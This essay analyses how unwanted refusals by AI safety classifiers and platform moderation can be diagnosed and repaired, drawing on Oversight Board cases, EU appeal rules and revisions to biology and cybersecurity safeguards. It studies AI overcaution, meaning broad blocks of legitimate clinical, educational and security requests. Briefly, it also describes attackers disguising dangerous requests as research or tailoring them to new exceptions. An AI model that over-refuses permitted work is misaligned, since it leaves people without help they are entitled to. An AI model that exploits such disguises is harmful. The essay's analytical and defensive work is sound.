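The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a drawing that imitates the crest of Colombia's national police and shows three officers beating a person on the ground. A Facebook user posted it in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because it matched an entry in an image bank covering criminal organisations. A reviewer had added the cartoon by mistake, although Meta's procedure requires two reviewers to agree before adding an image to that kind of bank.

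Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of the appeals, or 98 percent. That success rate triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank about a month later, when the Board raised the case. This user's appeal had failed. Meta dropped its first reason for the removal and cited its rule on violence and incitement instead, which was also a mistake.

The Board found that unclear rules had not caused the removal, so this is the clearest implementation error of the four cases. It also shows the limits of handling appeals one at a time, since each successful appeal restored a post but left the entry in place, where it could remove the next copy. Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find the root cause of false positives.

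### Removals that Meta called enforcement errors

The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) concerns two Instagram posts by a couple in the United States who identify as transgender and non-binary. Both pictures show bare chests with the nipples covered, and the captions ask for donations towards one partner's chest surgery. Meta removed the posts as sexual solicitation. After the Board took up the cases, Meta restored the posts and called the removals "enforcement errors".

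The Board agreed that the posts broke no rule, but put much of the blame on the company's written instructions. Meta's public policy on implied solicitation has two elements: an indirect offer of or request for sex, and something sexually suggestive. Its internal guidance went further, counting a link to a social media profile or a subscription site as an offer, and female breasts covered by hands or objects as a suggestive pose. The couple's fundraising link technically counted as an offer under this guidance. A reviewer who took the breasts for a woman's would have thought the picture showed a suggestive pose.

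Meta knew that its guidance could have this effect. It gave the Board the example of a model who credits a photographer by tagging them in a photo with a pose that a reviewer finds suggestive. The post meets both internal criteria, so the reviewer may remove it, even though nobody is soliciting anything.

Where the fault lies depends on which text counts as the policy. If the public rule is the policy, the rule was sound but the guidance misstated it to reviewers, which is a transmission error. If the guidance is part of the policy, as it would be for anyone diagnosing a classifier that had to follow it, then the policy itself was too broad. In both cases, more training on the same guidance would have produced more of the same removals. The term "enforcement error" obscures this because it suggests that the reviewers just made a mistake.

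The reviewers had also disagreed. On the first post, human moderators found no violation after three user reports, and another moderator removed it after a fourth. On the second, two human reviews cleared the post before a third condemned it. The Board saw this as a sign that the rules were unclear. It may also be partly chance. If each reviewer wrongly removes an acceptable post 5 percent of the time, and the reviewers err independently, the probability that at least one of four reviews ends in removal is

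1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%.

A system that keeps rechecking a post until somebody objects will therefore produce many wrongful removals even under a clear rule.

The Board's most ambitious recommendation concerned a different policy, on nudity. Reviewers had to judge a person's sex from a picture, then consider gender identity and sometimes the type of surgery and the visible scarring. The Board called the standard unworkable and asked Meta for clear criteria that don't discriminate by sex or gender.

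That criticism is of the rule itself, but it is less closely connected to these two removals than the decision suggests. The posts complied with the nudity policy, and Meta had removed them under another policy. Nudity classifiers had twice sent one of the posts for review, but too much time had passed for Meta to say which policies all its other automated systems had been enforcing. As a remedy, some Board members favoured a rule that ignores sex and gender, while others doubted that Meta could then stop people from sharing intimate pictures without consent. In its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post with a Photo*, Meta marked the recommendation "Implementing in Part".

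### When the company admits the mistake

Meta restored the posts in all four cases after the Board selected them, so the Board's findings about the posts were hardly in dispute. The Board also has a shorter procedure for admitted mistakes like these, called a summary decision. Its page *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines this as an analysis of Meta's original decision when the company reverses that decision after the Board selects a case. Summary decisions are still binding, but recommendations appear in the longer standard decisions.

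A recent summary decision, listed on Meta's *Oversight Board* page, deals with five Facebook and Instagram posts in which people used slurs about themselves or in a positive way. A system that recognises a word but misses its context could easily flag such posts. The exception that covers them could also be too vague for reviewers to apply consistently. Meta's reversal shows that the original outcome was wrong, but establishing which of these problems caused it takes more work.

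The same difficulty arose on a larger scale in October 2026. Inforrm's *Global Freedom of Expression, Columbia University* (2026) reports protests over restrictions on Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and his supporters, and over Instagram's closure of an account run by the organisers of the "No Kings" rallies in the United States. Meta spoke of "technical incidents", and the Board, in a statement on elections, called them "recurring enforcement failures". Both descriptions imply that the rules were misapplied, not that the rules themselves were wrong. To check this, an outsider would need to know which rule the systems had applied to each account.

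### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a company that restricts a user's content for breaking its terms to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must say which term the content breaches and why, give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to challenge the decision.

This is nearly enough for a diagnosis. Reviewers can check whether the cited clause supports the removal, and if they know that software made the decision, they can look for similar mistakes elsewhere. But a company can comply by citing a whole policy, such as Meta's adult nudity policy, which had at least 18 further internal criteria on nipples and the exceptions for them. The stated reason may also be wrong, as both of Meta's explanations for removing the police cartoon were.

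Article 20 requires online platforms to offer a free internal appeal and bars them from deciding appeals by automation alone. In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's appeal system didn't let users explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026), Meta has promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files.

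Appeals are more useful for diagnosis when the form includes a text box. A nurse might write "I'm treating a patient", which suggests that the rule is missing an exception, a specification error. A baker might write that sourdough doesn't make anyone ill, which suggests that the classifier misapplied the rule, an implementation error. If the form has only a button marked "appeal", the two complaints look the same.

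Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified body outside the company. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there were eleven such bodies by September 2026. Users currently pay nothing, and the platform bears the costs whether it wins or loses. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this encourages the bodies to put the number of cases ahead of handling them well. The decisions don't bind the platforms, which only have to engage with the process in good faith.

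One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, but its reviews are narrower than the Board's. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), published in May, reviewers check whether a platform's decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including any exceptions the platform makes on human-rights grounds. The Centre's decisions contain no general observations about those policies.

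The centre is therefore well suited to finding implementation errors. In one case, Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer who had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules required. The centre decided for the photographer, and Meta restored the picture. A body with this remit would help the baker in the same way, but it would have to tell the nurse that the refusal followed the policy.

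### Why overturn rates mislead

The latest figures, from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), cover 43,000 disputes the centre received between October 2025 and September 2026. Where it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 74 percent of the time, up from 59 percent in its previous report. These figures don't show that platforms get three quarters of all their decisions wrong.

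People choose whether to appeal, and those with a good case are probably more likely to do so. Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, w the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and r the share of correctly treated users who appeal. If reviewers make no mistakes, the overturn rate is

ew / (ew + (1 − e)r).

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 2 percent of the removals are wrong. If 10 percent of the 2,000 wrongly treated users appeal and 0.2 percent of the other 98,000 do, the platform receives 200 valid appeals and 196 invalid ones. The overturn rate is 51 percent, although 98 percent of the removals were correct. A platform that was wrong about 51 percent of its removals would have the same overturn rate if both groups were equally likely to appeal.

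The police cartoon is an exception. The removed posts all contained the same image, so the 215 appeals raised nearly the same question, and it mattered little which users had chosen to complain. An AI developer could get the same benefit by grouping near-identical refusals. If reviewers reverse nearly every refusal of a question about sourdough, something is wrong with how the system handles sourdough, whatever the overall overturn rate.

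A platform needs the representative sample that the Board recommended in the breast cancer case to estimate the error rate for all removals. If 2 percent of all removals were mistakes, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 mistakes, give or take nine, which is precise enough to rule out an error rate of 51 percent.

Some users complain that a platform removed their post, and others that it left up somebody else's. Only the removals resemble unwanted refusals by an AI model. In the May report, the centre overturned 52 percent of the removals it reviewed and 63 percent of the decisions to leave content up.

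A change in the mix can move the total by itself. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports on disputes about suspected scams that platforms had left online, of which the centre had reviewed only 45 by the end of March. If the overturn rate for everything else had stayed at 59 percent, scam cases would have to make up

(74 − 59) / (86 − 59) ≈ 56%

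of all reviewed cases to explain the whole rise. They probably explain part of it.

Dispute bodies also differ in what they count. When a platform doesn't send the disputed content, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour without having seen it. Such decisions made up 72 percent of the total in the May report. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has a similar practice, which Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, describe. (They work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software.)

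| Dispute body and period | Overturn rate for all decisions | Overturn rate after review of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | 88% | 59% |
| User Rights, 2025 | 84.4% | 72.1% |

The 88 percent comes from adding the centre's 7,378 default decisions to the 1,714 it overturned after review, out of 10,285. For User Rights, the second figure covers the cases that received a substantive legal review. Mixing the columns can make one body look far harsher than another, and it can hide a trend. RTÉ reported that overturned decisions made up more than three quarters of the total in the centre's first transparency report, which is close to the latest 74 percent. But about two thirds of those overturned decisions were default decisions, so the centre had overturned only about half of the cases it reviewed.

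The cases in which the centre received the content may not be typical either. In the year to September 2026, it asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. If platforms find it easier to supply some kinds of content than others, the reviewed cases are a skewed sample of appeals that were already skewed.

Even a perfectly measured overturn rate wouldn't distinguish bad rules from misapplied ones. At the Oversight Board, a user can win on either ground. Within a company, a sensible reviewer may let the nurse's question through without noticing that the rule covers it, and that reversal will look the same in the statistics as the baker's. A low rate can be just as misleading, because appeals against a very broad rule will all fail if reviewers apply it faithfully.

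Some reversals involve no finding. User Rights lets platforms reconsider before it rules, and 35.8 percent of its completed cases ended with the platform reversing its own decision. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 percent at another. The difference may reflect how willing each company is to argue over a single post as much as how often it makes mistakes.

### What AI developers tell their users

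AI developers offer less of an appeals process than content platforms do. In June 2026, after criticism, Anthropic made a previously hidden safeguard visible to users. It also added reasons for refusals and channels for reporting mistakes.

Users can't appeal against a safeguard they don't know about. If it affects their answers, they may think the model has done a poor job. The developer then receives no complaints and may conclude that the safeguard is accurate. Facebook's lost guidance on prisoners went unnoticed for much the same reason, although in that case the exception was hidden rather than the removal.

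A refusal reason and a reporting button still leave most of the diagnosis undone. The Claude Code notice about the giraffe question referred to the Usage Policy as a whole. A reason that named biology would help the user more, but the nurse, the teacher and the baker would all get the same one. The developer would need to keep a fuller record to tell their cases apart.

| Entry in the record | What it helps to establish |
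|---|---|
| The request, with any background the software sent along | Whether the classifier reacted to something the user never typed |
| The version of the policy in force and the clause relied on | Whether the written rule supports the refusal |
| The score and the threshold | Whether the refusal falls within a safety margin |
| The user's explanation | Whether the user disputes the rule or its application |
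| The reviewer's finding on the rule, separate from the outcome | Which team should act after a reversal |

The clause is the hardest entry to supply. A model that reads its policy at each request can cite one, though the citation may not reflect how it reached the verdict. A classifier trained on a constitution produces a score without citing a clause. The developer can ask another model to find a clause that would support the refusal, but reviewers should treat the result as a reconstruction. The search is most informative when it finds no such clause, because the refusal is then probably an implementation error.

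An attacker who learns the clause and the score after each refusal can use them to adjust the next attempt. In the Öcalan case, the Board acknowledged Facebook's similar worry that people would exploit its internal rules, but still objected to keeping key exceptions secret. A developer could tell users which published clause it relied on and withhold the scores. The baker could then say "this clause isn't about bread", but an attacker wouldn't learn how close a request had come to getting through.

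European law may not soon require AI developers to offer similar appeals. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026. But under the Act, the duty to give reasons applies to hosting services, and the duties on internal appeals and outside dispute bodies apply to online platforms, so being listed as a search engine doesn't by itself trigger them. A refusal to answer a question is also not obviously a restriction on something the user has posted. An Instagram user in Brazil and a Facebook user in Czechia each had an outside body examine a removal, but the nurse would probably have to rely on the developer's own reporting channel.

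## Revising the rule and measuring what the revision fixed

If enough nurses use that reporting channel and the tests show that the rule's wording is at fault, the policy writers have to change the rule. For a classifier trained on a constitution, rewording the rule is only the first step, as Anthropic's revision of its biology safeguards in the summer of 2026 shows.

### The biology revision of August 2026

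Anthropic had launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology blocked. Over several weeks Anthropic narrowed the block, in this order:

1. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution, describing benign uses in detail so as to carve them out of what the classifier blocks.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. The developers produced new training data from the revised text.
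4. They retrained the classifier on that data.
5. They checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content while allowing a wider range of benign requests.

It makes sense to ask the experts before generating the data, because any mistake left in the rule spreads to the training examples. An automated loop like the one He and colleagues built can make a rule easier to agree on, but a biologist has to judge whether it allows the right things.

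The revised safeguards let through far more questions about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology, and they gave healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. The nurse's question about a positive blood culture concerns a laboratory result, and the teacher's would probably count as education. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, calls the change "a rewrite, not a removal". Anthropic planned to verify professionals and give them access to Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions. It kept that arrangement in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

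The June launch rule was not a specification error when Anthropic wrote it, because the company wanted a broad block and knew it would also stop legitimate requests. By August the rule was outdated, because Anthropic had a more precise classifier that could block the weapon-maker without blocking the nurse.

A revision also changes how to diagnose the complaints that follow it. Constantin quotes an observer who joked after the update that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". In June, Anthropic would have intended a refusal like that. The revised policy allows elementary biology, so the same refusal would now suggest either a classifier error or a request that fell within the remaining safety margin.

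### What the 85 percent counts

In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent across its products. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the figure as an 85 percent drop for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. These descriptions can imply very different overall reductions. Suppose the launch classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks in a day, 400 on elementary questions and 600 on professional research. If only the elementary fallbacks fell by 85 percent, 60 of them would remain along with all 600 others, so the total would fall by 34 percent, to 660.

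If all biology fallbacks really did fall by 85 percent, 150 of the 1,000 would remain. Assuming that the new classifier still blocks every harmful and dual-use request that the old one blocked, such requests can't have made up more than 15 percent of the fallbacks at launch in June.

That assumption is the weak point, because Anthropic's announcement gave no figure for how many harmful requests the new classifier misses and no indication of whether the number had changed. The word "generally" also allows for exceptions. A developer can always cut fallbacks by raising the score needed for a block, so a drop in fallbacks alone doesn't show that a classifier has become more precise.

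The cost formula used earlier for thresholds shows how few misses would matter. Suppose 8,500 requests that the old system blocked now get an answer, h of them are harmful, and answering a harmful request is 999 times as bad as refusing a benign one. The revision does more good than harm only if

8,500 − h > 999h, or h < 8.5.

Nine harmful requests would outweigh the benefit to the other 8,491 people. The break-even rate for harmful requests is 0.1 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is lower, a team would have to review about 3,000 newly answered requests without finding a harmful one. Even then, the sample would reflect only the people who were asking before the change. Attackers who learn of a new exception will word their requests to fit it, so the exception may need its own conditions.

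Developers can also keep monitoring after the release. In June 2025, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini deployed less than a week earlier, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI had intended that version to improve response length. If a change unrelated to the safety rules can raise the number of flags, a change that deliberately relaxes a rule needs at least as much monitoring.

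### A new rule and a new classifier in one release

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it changed the rule on searching for vulnerabilities and improved a classifier at the same time. In July, Anthropic had aimed to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models couldn't easily find. The new rule lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifier still blocks searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that users receive. Anthropic thinks those searches are more often used for attacks, since attackers often don't have the source code. Penetration testing and writing exploits also remain blocked.

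The new rule is easier to apply than the old one, which required the classifier to predict how hard a flaw would be to find. The new rule depends on whether the user has supplied source code or a binary, which is usually clear from the request. Some of the classifier's earlier mistakes may therefore have come from a rule that no classifier could have applied well.

Anthropic told users of Claude Code to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, and credited both changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that the interventions had been a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the interventions were part of the reason users wanted to depend less on Claude. The team needs to know which change helped users, because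 it has to decide whether to spend the next month on the rule or on the classifier.

Elsewhere, the same announcement describes the 60 percent as a drop in "false positives", due in part to the new permission to look for vulnerabilities. This makes some of the policy writers' work look like an improvement in the classifier. When Fable 5 blocked a search for a flaw that no other model could find, it did what Anthropic intended in July, and the Fable 5.1 system card's definition of a false positive excludes intended blocks.

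The system card's tests partly separate the effects of the two repairs. In one test, Anthropic sampled vulnerability-finding requests from its traffic and had a language model grade them. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the defensive searches than Fable 5 did, and about as few as Opus 5, which already allowed searches of source code. Much of that improvement presumably comes from the revised rule. The other test, on purely defensive coding, covers work that Anthropic classed as benign under both the old and new rules. A drop in blocks there can't come from moving requests out of a forbidden category, so it seems to measure the classifier alone.

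The distinction between specification and implementation errors may not be quite clean, because Anthropic credits its revised policy with helping to reduce implementation errors too. One possible explanation is that finding a flaw in source code looks much like repairing it. Once examples of finding flaws are no longer labeled "harmful", a classifier is less likely to flag repairs. A rule change can thus prevent implementation errors on requests whose correct verdict never changed.

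For cybersecurity, Anthropic published more about missed harmful requests than it did for the biology revision. It measured recall, the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flag, and reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test. But a test that a classifier gets entirely right can't show whether a new version has become slightly worse at catching harder cases.

### Relabelling old blocks under both rules

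A team with access to its own logs can separate the old specification errors from the implementation errors more exactly. It takes a random sample of requests that the old system blocked and has reviewers judge each one twice, once under the old rule and once under the new. The reviewers shouldn't know which rule is newer.

| Request | Old rule supports a block? | New rule supports a block? | Diagnosis of the old block |
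|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a security architect's résumé | No | No | Implementation error |
| Find a flaw in source code that no other model can find | Yes | No | Specification error |
| Run a penetration test | Yes | Yes | No error under either rule |
| Find a flaw in a binary that other tools can also find | No | Yes | Implementation error that the new rule would turn into a correct block |

The diagnosis for the binary is debatable. In July, Anthropic classed flaws that other tools could find as low-risk, and it blocked some low-risk requests on purpose as a safety margin. Reviewers need a separate label for these deliberate blocks, or they will record them as mistakes.

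Calling the source-code block a specification error also assumes that the policy writers would have wanted the new rule from the start if they had thought about it. They may instead have wanted the old rule in July and changed their minds once the safeguards improved. In that case, the old rule was right at first and later became outdated, as with biology. The wording of the old and new rules would be the same in both cases, so the team has to ask the writers or consult their notes.

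The sample doesn't have to be large. If reviewers relabel 400 old blocks and attribute 30 percent of them to the old rule, the true share is probably within 4.5 percentage points of that. Reviewer errors add further uncertainty. For example, a reviewer who reads the old rule too broadly will attribute some of the classifier's mistakes to the rule.

Relabelling shows why the old system blocked requests, but the team has to run those requests again to find out whether the new system allows them. The new classifier may still block a request that the new rule allows.

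### Dividing the improvement

The team needs four versions of the system, one for each pairing of an old or new rule with an old or new classifier. Here "classifier" means everything apart from the rule, such as the base model and the training method. Suppose the team runs the same harmless requests through all four and counts the blocks. These numbers are invented:

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
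|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 100 | 75 |
| New rule | 70 | 40 |

Together the two changes removed 60 blocks, but the share due to each depends on which one the team counts first. If the team starts with the rule, blocks fall from 100 to 70, and the new classifier then reduces them to 40, so each change gets credit for 30. If the team starts with the classifier, blocks fall from 100 to 75, and the new rule then reduces them to 40, so the classifier gets credit for 25 and the rule for 35.

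Both calculations are correct, and they answer different questions. The new rule would have removed 30 blocks if the team had changed nothing else. If the team went back to the old rule now, 35 blocks would return. A team that wants a single number can average over the two orders:

Rule: (30 + 35)/2 = 32.5

Classifier: (30 + 25)/2 = 27.5

In game theory, this average is called the Shapley value. The shares are convenient for a report because they always add up to the whole improvement, here 60. However, they don't show how the two changes interact. Separately, the changes remove 30 and 25 blocks, or 55 in all, but together they remove 60. If neither change causes any new blocks, at least five requests got an answer only because the team made both repairs.

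The nurse's request could be one of them, if the old rule covered it and the old classifier also reacted to the word "culture". An engineer who tried each repair alone on that request would have seen no improvement either time, and might have concluded that neither the rule nor the classifier was at fault.

More than five requests may have needed both repairs. Suppose ten requests would have got through after either repair alone. The 55 then includes those ten twice, so the separate repairs account for only 45 different requests, and 15 needed both. The team can't detect this overlap from the totals, so it should keep the verdict on each request under all four versions.

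Filling in the table takes four runs if the classifier reads its policy at each request. For a trained classifier, the team also has to build two systems it will never deploy, one trained by the old method on the new constitution and one by the new method on the old constitution. Because retraining alone can change some verdicts, the team should train each version several times before trusting a difference of five blocks.

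The team should also run a set of harmful requests through all four versions. If the new classifier lets more of them through than the old one under both rules, then some of the 25 blocks it removed disappeared because it is more lenient in general. Anthropic's 60 percent figure compares only the old system with the new one, equivalent to 100 and 40 in the table, so outsiders can't divide it between the rule and the classifier.

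### How OpenAI revises its Model Spec

OpenAI and Anthropic each maintain a long public document on how their models should behave. These documents govern the models, not the classifiers around them, so a fallback from Fable 5 doesn't come from a clause in Claude's constitution. The companies still face the same problem of keeping track of what each change to the rules did.

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the text or propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final version. Outsiders contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and a process OpenAI calls collective alignment. In February 2025, OpenAI put the text in the public domain and began publishing versions of it on GitHub, where anyone can compare them line by line.

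OpenAI published three short notes describing its main updates between September and December 2025, and another for the August 18, 2026 edition. That edition clarifies how models should handle false premises, adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removes guidance written for models that predate reasoning. For example, OpenAI used to tell models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training.

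OpenAI made its clearest amendment about refusals in September 2025, when it changed the prescribed refusal style to "safe completion". A model that might once have declined outright should now give whatever help it safely can. OpenAI expected this to make responses near the safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reported that an earlier edition of the Model Spec had addressed a related complaint by explicitly allowing models to discuss controversial topics.

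A change like safe completion is hard to measure by counting refusals. If a model used to decline a question and now answers a third of it, the refusal count drops, though the user may have gained very little. A team that makes such a change should also have reviewers compare how useful the old and new responses are.

OpenAI's Model Spec Evals try to cover as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of example scenarios. OpenAI uses them to find places where a model departs from the spec or interprets it in an unintended way. Newer models comply more in the results, but OpenAI concedes that a small part of the trend comes from judging older models by rules written after them. As with Fable 5.1, the rule and the system changed together. Scoring each model under the version in force at its release, as well as under the latest one, would show how much of the trend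 this explains.

When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the document. Allowing both is reasonable, since either may be wrong, but it also lets a developer improve its compliance score by rewriting the rule to match what the model already does. Public versions of the document are a good protection against that, because anyone can see whether the rule or the behaviour changed. Not every mismatch is an error, since OpenAI usually writes the document for a point up to three months ahead and a model may not match it yet.

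### How Anthropic revises Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and a replacement in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that one of the main reasons for the change was that Claude had trouble applying the old guidelines to new situations. According to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), the replacement relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles, but keeps some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic uses the document in training to generate synthetic data and rank responses.

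Claude's new constitution runs to 84 pages and is written primarily for Claude itself, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

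The evening after Claude's new constitution came out, about 15 people, most of them working in AI safety, met to discuss it. In *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, they recommended adding more examples of difficult cases, more information about the training process, and data on whether the new text had changed Claude's behaviour. The data would matter most for diagnosis. When a principle is deliberately open, training determines much of what it means in practice, so someone who has only the text can't tell whether an odd refusal comes from the principle or from the way Claude learned it.

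A commenter objected to the request for more examples, arguing that any attempt to cover every difficult case is bound to fail. The commenter said Anthropic is betting that a model with good values will work out the right answer in situations nobody described. The critics replied that adding a few more examples would take little effort.

### Many specific amendments or a few general principles

The argument for general principles resembles the argument for reading rules by their purpose. An instruction to prevent biological weapons without obstructing medicine doesn't need to be amended to cover blood cultures or other clinical questions nobody anticipated.

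Specific amendments also accumulate. Thirty clauses form 435 pairs that could conflict, and few teams will check them all. Exceptions make a policy harder for a classifier to follow, as the SafePyramid results showed, so a new clause that fixes one refusal could cause several others.

OpenAI argues for explicit rules because greater intelligence doesn't settle which risks are acceptable. A model given only "be helpful and safe" would make those choices itself, and people would have no text to dispute. A model also sees little of the user's situation, and a specific rule makes its answers more predictable. Clear rules let people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", which a team must decide after every unwanted refusal. Claude's constitution accepts much of this. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* says that clear rules make violations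 easier to identify and models harder to manipulate, and that relying on good judgment means losing some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability".

The case for specific rules seems stronger for a safety classifier, because it is usually smaller than the model it guards, it receives requests from people trying to deceive it, and somebody will have to explain its mistakes. Anthropic's practice fits this. It moved Claude towards general principles in January, but in the summer it repaired the biology classifier by describing the benign uses in more detail.

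Policy writers can still keep the number of clauses down. Suppose they responded to complaints by adding exceptions for nurses, then doctors, then patients asking about their own results. All three exceptions exist because explaining a test result doesn't help anyone make a weapon, so the writers could replace them with one clause that allows people to ask what a medical test result means. Before they do, they can relabel old requests under both versions to see which verdicts differ. A veterinarian's question about a sick cow, for instance, might get a different verdict under the shorter text, and the writers can decide whether they want that before training the classifier on it.

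## Clauses that keep a new exception from being abused

An exception that lets people ask what a medical test result means will help the nurse, but it also gives a cover story to anyone who wants to get around the rest of the organism rule. Anthropic warned in August that sophisticated actors already know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Policy writers therefore usually add a condition that withdraws the exception from people who use it for the purpose the rule forbids. The condition can also cause unwanted refusals, which are harder to diagnose because the fault may lie in the rule, the exception or the condition.

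### Rule, exception and condition

With a conditional exception for clinical care, the organism rule might read:

- General rule: block help identifying or growing disease-causing organisms.
- Exception: allow questions about diagnosing or treating a patient.
- Anti-abuse clause: the exception does not apply to requests for help growing an organism.

A classifier has to check the general rule first, then the exception, then the anti-abuse clause, moving on only if the previous one covers the request. The rule and the exception both cover the nurse's question about a positive blood culture, but the anti-abuse clause doesn't, so the nurse gets an answer. The general rule doesn't cover the baker's question, so the classifier should allow it without checking the other two. But a classifier that treats the anti-abuse clause as a separate ban on helping anyone grow an organism will refuse the baker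 again.

The wording also determines how the classifier handles requests when it's unclear whether they meet the condition. "Allow unless the user wants to grow an organism" and "allow only if the request is clearly for patient care" give the same results in obvious cases. In doubtful cases, the classifier will allow the request under the first wording and refuse it under the second.

### Four kinds of condition

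| Condition on | Example for the clinical exception | What a classifier can observe |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asks for | No help growing an organism | The whole request and the whole reply |
| Purpose | Only for the care of a patient | What the user says about it, and whether the request fits |
| Who is asking | Only verified clinicians | Nothing reliable in the text; an account record, if the developer supplies one |
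| Pattern of use | Not for accounts that keep moving from patients to growing organisms | Nothing in a single exchange; the account's history, if the developer keeps it |

The policy writers care most about purpose, but a classifier can't observe it directly. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A vaccine researcher could therefore send the same request as a weapon-maker.

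A condition on what the user asks for is much easier to check than one on the user's purpose, but it only approximates purpose. Like any rule about a category, it will block some honest users and let some dishonest ones through.

### Starch that went to Switzerland and back

Courts have faced people who meet every written condition for a benefit and still defeat its purpose. The European Court of Justice set out the European Union's test for such an abuse of rights in *Emsland-Stärke GmbH v. Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2000). The European Community, the Union's predecessor, paid refunds to companies that exported farm products. In 1987 the German company Emsland-Stärke claimed refunds on starch products it had sold to two Swiss firms with the same address and management.

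The goods cleared Swiss customs and immediately left for Germany or Italy, unaltered and on the same transport. According to the European Commission, the round trip was profitable because import duties were low and the export refund was about twice the production refund. German customs investigators found out, and the authorities demanded about 320,000 marks back.

The Court accepted that the company had met all the formal conditions. It held that an exporter could still lose the refund if a national court found two things:

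1. Objectively, the purpose of the rules had not been achieved, "despite formal observance of the conditions".
2. Subjectively, the exporter intended to gain an advantage by creating those conditions artificially.

Collusion between the exporter and the importer would be evidence of that intention. A resale between the two linked Swiss firms could also help show that the operation was artificial.

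Each part protects traders whom the other part alone would penalize. Under the objective part alone, an honest exporter would lose the refund whenever a customer decided to send the goods back. A trader judged only on the subjective part could lose it for arranging a sale to qualify, even if the goods stayed in Switzerland as the rules intended.

A safety policy could use the same structure. The objective part would be whether the answer would help someone make a biological weapon, and the subjective part would be whether the user had invented a patient to get it. A worried pet owner who calls a sick cat "the patient" would pass both parts.

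But customs investigators worked from transport records and invoices after the goods had moved, and the authorities could ask for the money back. A classifier has to run before the user acts, usually on the conversation alone, and the developer can't take back an answer.

### The principal purpose test

Tax treaties reduce the tax on some cross-border income, and companies sometimes set up arrangements just to qualify. Thousands of treaties now contain the same safeguard, the principal purpose test, according to *The Meaning of the Principal Purpose Test*. *The Signalling Function of Article 29(9) of the OECD Model* quotes the version in the model treaty of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A company loses a benefit if it is "reasonable to conclude" that obtaining it was "one of the principal purposes" of the arrangement, unless granting it would be in line with the object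 and purpose of the relevant treaty provisions.

Van den Hurk (2021), in *Tax Treaties and Abuse*, reads this as a subjective test and an objective one. This resembles *Emsland-Stärke*, but the two tests have different roles. Under *Emsland-Stärke*, a court must find that both are met before it can call something an abuse, whereas under the treaties a finding about the company's purpose is enough to deny the benefit unless the objective test allows it. The subjective test is also easier to meet in the treaties, since obtaining the benefit need only be one of the principal purposes.

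Policy writers have to make the same choice about mixed motives. Suppose a hospital microbiologist asks about a patient's infection and also plans to use the answer in a lecture. A condition that the request be "only for patient care" excludes the microbiologist, while a condition that withdraws the exception from anyone seeking a weapon does not. The writers could also follow the treaties and withdraw the exception when a patient looks like a pretext, unless the answer would contain only what patient care requires.

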